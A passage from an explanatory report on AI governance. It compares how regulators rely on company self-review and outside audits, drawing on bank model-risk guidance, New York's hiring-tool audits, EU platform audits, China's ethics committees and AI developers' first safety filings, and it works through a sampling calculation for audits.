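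Planning can still help without much enforcement. Massachusetts required firms that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. These were the firms' own reports, and the projects that went ahead were probably the ones that saved money. A similar law might lead an AI company to fix a flaw that annoys its customers, but would do less for a job applicant who never learns that the software exists.

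### How a symbol becomes compliance

Edelman developed her argument by studying American employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but did not explain in detail what employers had to do. Employers introduced equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures, and their lawyers and personnel managers presented these as what the law required. Judges increasingly treated these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped to define the law that applied to them.

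For example, in 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims. The employer had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. This gives employers a good reason to create a complaints procedure. But the procedure protects employees much less if everyone who complains suffers for it and a judge looks only at the written version.

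Edelman's argument requires both decoupling and a regulator or court that accepts the symbol. A company with a weak ethics committee fits the argument only if officials who examined the committee treated its existence as proof that the company had managed its risks.

Both theories can be right. Coglianese and Lazer describe what a capable regulator could achieve, while Edelman explains why regulators may settle for what is easy to see. Good records would therefore include what officials and auditors examined, as well as how many firms complied.

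### American banks and their models

Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they might lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risk that such a model is wrong or misused. It became a common reference point for AI governance because it covered a model's whole life, including independent checks before use.

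On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it would apply to a credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot that explains loans to customers. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to determine the chatbot's controls.

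The most useful idea for AI companies is "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Many of the ethics staff in the interview studies had the expertise but not the standing. The agencies also write that a validation's quality depends on its rigour rather than on where the validators sit in the organisation. A symbolic committee would be unlikely to satisfy a supervisor who took these principles seriously.

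However, supervisors cannot enforce the guidance directly. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". Bank supervisors also have legal access to a bank's records and staff, while most of the new AI regulators lack comparable access to the companies they oversee.

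The banking rules are a good model for designing supervision, but they provide only weak public evidence that supervision works, because examination findings are generally confidential. Outsiders cannot count how many banks followed SR 11-7 or compare their losses with those of banks that did not.

### New York's hiring audits

Better figures are available for New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

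In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They spent up to 30 minutes on each search, and the researchers checked what the students found.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
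| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have posted the audit where the students could not find it. Some may send notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer has complied. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

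Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool whose score, ranking or other simplified output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human judgement. An employer that gives the score slightly less weight may not be covered, even if it uses the same software as a competitor that is. The recruitment feature might also fall outside the law, because it writes a summary instead of a score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

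The published audits looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors in a companion study reported that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio may attract a discrimination lawsuit, so breaking the law may be cheaper for some employers than complying. The maximum fine for one continuing violation would be $547,500 a year, but if an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine is only about $5,500.

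For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and the missing data could change the result. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex and ten of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would fall from 40% to 33% and the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. Some employers and auditors also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

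According to Wright and colleagues, the city department that enforces the law relied on complaints and had no power to open investigations on its own. They knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

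These results support Coglianese and Lazer's warning about regulators that cannot see enough. They fit Edelman's argument less well, because most employers did not produce even a symbolic audit. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere. That may have protected some applicants, or it may have sent them to human recruiters who were just as biased and whom nobody audits.

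### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a stronger audit rule. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, which covers moderation, advertising, transparency and the AI systems that recommend content. These services must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society.

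The first 19 audits came out in late 2024. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) tabulated their conclusions on each obligation that applied. The last row adds up her figures.

| Service | Complied | Partly | Did not comply | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
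| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| All 19 services | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

The auditors found full compliance in about 81% of the 1,305 cases and reached no verdict in about 8%. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, reports different figures for the same round, with 72% positive and 11% negative opinions, probably because it classifies partial compliance differently. For the second round, a year later, it reports 79% positive and 6% negative. Even so, 19 of the 23 services in that round received a negative overall opinion, because failing a single obligation is enough to receive one.

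The improvement may be real, since platforms had a year to fix what the first auditors had found. But the second round also included new services, and auditors, whom the platforms choose and pay, may have become easier to satisfy. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. FTI found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the European Commission's open investigation and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired a different firm, BDO.

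BDO gave no opinion on the matters the Commission was investigating. It was following guidance from an industry group whose members include BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. That is a fair reason for caution, but an auditor could still describe the evidence it did see. If auditors stay silent whenever there is an investigation, they will say less about the companies that most worry regulators than about other companies.

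Albert found that most first-round auditors judged compliance with the risk duties by checking whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. Three auditors recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but they did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* also notes that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. In those cases the auditor accepted a standard that the company wrote, which is close to what Edelman described.

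However, the Commission relied on its own findings, rather than simply accepting the audits, when it fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. Zornetta also notes that a favourable audit finding on outsiders' access to X's public data contradicted the Commission's preliminary charges. A government investigation may therefore reach a different conclusion than even a fairly critical auditor does.

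The DSA requires auditors to give "reasonable assurance", which means positively confirming that the information is materially correct. The weaker "limited assurance" requires only that they have found no sign of a serious error. Financial auditors can give reasonable assurance because they have decades of shared accounting rules, but the first DSA auditors had no agreed benchmarks for a good risk assessment. An auditor who examines an AI company's safety framework will have much the same problem.

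### China's ethics committees

China requires companies working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up a review committee if their research touches sensitive ethical questions, under trial measures that the Ministry of Science and Technology and other national bodies issued in 2023. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the company. The company must register the committee with the government and file a yearly report on its work.

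Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include systems that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where people's safety or health is at risk. Outside review is a stronger check than a company committee alone because the developer does not have the last word.

A national register can show how many committees exist, but that number, like a count of release reviews, doesn't show how well they work. To judge that, we would need to know how many projects the committees refused or changed, and whether outside experts disagreed with their decisions. The online retailer in Ren and colleagues' interviews aimed to be only the "second least" compliant. A company like that could appoint seven suitable people to a committee and rarely ask them anything difficult.

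The Chinese rule is an unusual test of Edelman's theory because the government prescribes the structure itself, whereas American employers invented symbolic structures because the law was vague. This makes it easy to catch a company with no committee, but harder to object to one whose committee approves everything.

### First filings by AI developers

So far, most of the evidence on AI developers comes from their own reports. In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD analysed the first 20 reports under the G7's Hiroshima framework. The organisations generally described some way of identifying risks and testing their systems, including adversarial testing. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage, and mainly large technology companies used them.

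These 20 organisations volunteered, so they are probably more careful than average, or at least more interested in appearing careful. The reports can show that a practice has become common enough for companies to mention, but not that companies do it well. Repeating the exercise would be more informative if the OECD asked for a few numbers each time, such as how many releases each company delayed.

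California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and an early dispute shows how hard it may be to judge compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

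Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework, so a case like this depends on what the developer meant by a sentence it wrote. A regulator that always accepted the developer's reading would do what Edelman feared. Reading every unclear sentence against the developer would sometimes be unfair, but it would give companies a reason to write clearly.

The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in December 2025 provide a baseline from just before the law took effect. Scoring their successors on the same 65 criteria would show whether the written commitments became stronger or vaguer.

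### Sixty reviews out of 2,500

Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and the White House Accord promises external auditors sooner. Suppose an auditor examines a company that carried out 2,500 release reviews in a year, about as many as Microsoft reports for generative AI. The auditor picks 60 at random, reads each file carefully and finds no faults.

A sample of 60 sound files still leaves room for many faulty reviews. If 5% of all reviews were faulty, each file would have a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance of drawing 60 sound files would be about 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the share of faulty reviews is below about 5%, which is some 120 reviews. Dividing three by the sample size is a quick way to estimate this limit. To bring it down to 1%, or 25 faulty reviews, the auditor would have to read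 about 280 files.

The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. The auditor may miss many if a file can look complete even though the reviewer never tested the product. If the auditor notices only half of the faults, the limit would be about 240 faulty reviews.

An auditor could get a more useful result by drawing all 60 files from the 450 or so cases that the company considers most sensitive. If none had faults, the auditor could conclude that no more than about 20 reviews in that group were faulty. But this would leave the other cases unexamined, including any risky product that triage had wrongly sent through on the standard checklist, so it would be sensible to take some files from both groups.

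Even a perfect sample of completed reviews will miss products that were never reviewed. The auditor should therefore also sample products from the company's launch records and check whether each has a review. New York's researchers could not do this for hiring tools because nobody had a list of the employers that used them.

The auditor needs several other kinds of evidence as well:

- Refused, withdrawn and delayed cases show whether reviewers can stop a launch. The auditor should check whether any refused product came out later under another name.
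- Access to the products lets the auditor rerun some of the tests and compare the results with the file. For the recruitment feature, this could mean submitting paired applications to the version that customers use.
- Private interviews can reveal what a file leaves out, such as a reviewer who had twenty minutes for a case or a manager who asked for softer wording. The auditor should choose whom to interview and include people who have left.
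- Incident reports and complaints show which problems appeared after approval, so the auditor can check whether the reviewer could have foreseen them.

Laws often leave these points open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) shows that the New York law leaves much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could examine the same tool and reach different conclusions. An auditor who needs the client's business next year also has a reason to choose a test that is easier to pass.

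### Four ways to take over company practice

A government that wants to build on what companies already do has four main options. It can make them publish documents, encourage them to get certified, require outside audits or send in its own supervisors. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above and the laws and standards in the previous section.

| | Disclosure | Certification | External audit | Direct supervision |
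|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Medium, mostly fees and staff time | High | High, and the state needs its own experts |
| Risk of capture | High if the company decides what to publish | Medium to high, because the company pays the certifier and chooses the scope | High if the company can replace a critical auditor | Medium, because supervisors may rely on the industry for information and jobs |
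| Burden on small firms | Low if the form is short | Heavy for their size | Very heavy, so laws usually exempt them | Adjustable, since supervisors can concentrate on the riskiest firms |
| Fit across countries | Good, though definitions differ | Best, because one international standard can serve many countries | Fair, if countries accept each other's audits | Poor, because a supervisor's powers mostly end at the border |

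Disclosure takes little enough work that almost every company can be required to do it, but someone has to read and check what companies publish. Certification suits a company that sells in many countries and wants to show customers that it has a working management system. Neither disclosure nor certification gives outsiders much power over a company that hides a serious problem.

External audit and direct supervision can go deeper than self-review, and they work better together. An auditor can read far more files than a small agency could, while the agency can demand documents and punish a company that misleads the auditor. An agency without its own expertise cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer similarly argue that when firms use private auditors of any kind, the regulator has to judge both whether the firm complied and whether its auditor should have caught a failure.

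Countries can also review safety plans for the same risk at different stages. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, whereas the United States checked them afterwards, largely because its regulator had fewer resources per plant. Advance approval of AI safety frameworks would catch a bad threshold before a company relied on it. It would also make the regulator partly responsible for the threshold and could delay every later change while officials reviewed it.

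### What industry and its critics say

Companies argue that they know their own systems best and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Coglianese and Lazer largely agree, and this is the main reason to use management-based regulation. But a firm that knows its hidden hazards best is also best able to keep them hidden. Its expertise is a good reason to let it choose its safeguards, but not to let it be the only judge of whether they work.

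Industry's second argument is that publishing bad results exposes honest companies to lawsuits, while companies that never test are safe. The New York record suggests that this is a real problem. Lawmakers could give some protection to companies that test properly, publish the results and fix faults quickly. American environmental regulators have similarly tried to reassure firms that they will generally not use internal audits against them. Any such protection would have to be narrow, because someone who lost a job because of a biased tool still needs the evidence to make a claim.

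Auditors also say they need agreed standards to judge a company fairly. They do for broad questions, such as whether a risk is acceptable, but much less for factual ones. An auditor can report that a company launched a product before its review, or that a published test result does not match the internal data, without any new standard.

Critics worry about "audit washing", where a company uses a weak audit to look trustworthy. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, found employers and vendors describing New York's narrow audits as though they were full tests of bias. It would help if audit reports clearly stated what the auditor did not examine, especially on the first page, where a job applicant might read it.

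The critics' strongest complaint is that companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in a two-year trial with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, auditors hired by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

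The effect on AI audits might be smaller, because an AI safety review is harder to judge than chimney emissions are to measure. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and one chosen at random might know little about frontier models. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each developer for several years and recheck part of the firm's work. Under that system, X could not have replaced FTI after one critical report.

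Civil-society groups also want regulators to keep all audits in one public place, in a standard format. This would have saved Gerchick and colleagues much of their searching and prevented employers from overwriting old results. Companies could reasonably object to publishing trade secrets or details that help attackers, but most of the New York summaries contain only a few tables of hiring rates.

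Smaller firms have a better case against broad audit duties, since a full audit could cost more than their product earns. But exempting them entirely would leave some risky products unchecked, because a small vendor can sell hiring software to hundreds of employers. A short declaration would be cheaper. Each employer would state whether it uses such software and, if it believes the law does not apply, explain why. This would take perhaps an hour and would let researchers distinguish employers that don't use the software from those that chose not to disclose it.

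Deng and colleagues ask regulators to value substantive accountability above procedural compliance, and most critics would agree. But officials can check procedures more cheaply than substantive accountability, and can defend those findings more easily in court. An agency with twenty staff and hundreds of companies to oversee will probably check mostly procedures. It could still test a few products itself each year and compare the results with the companies' own reviews.
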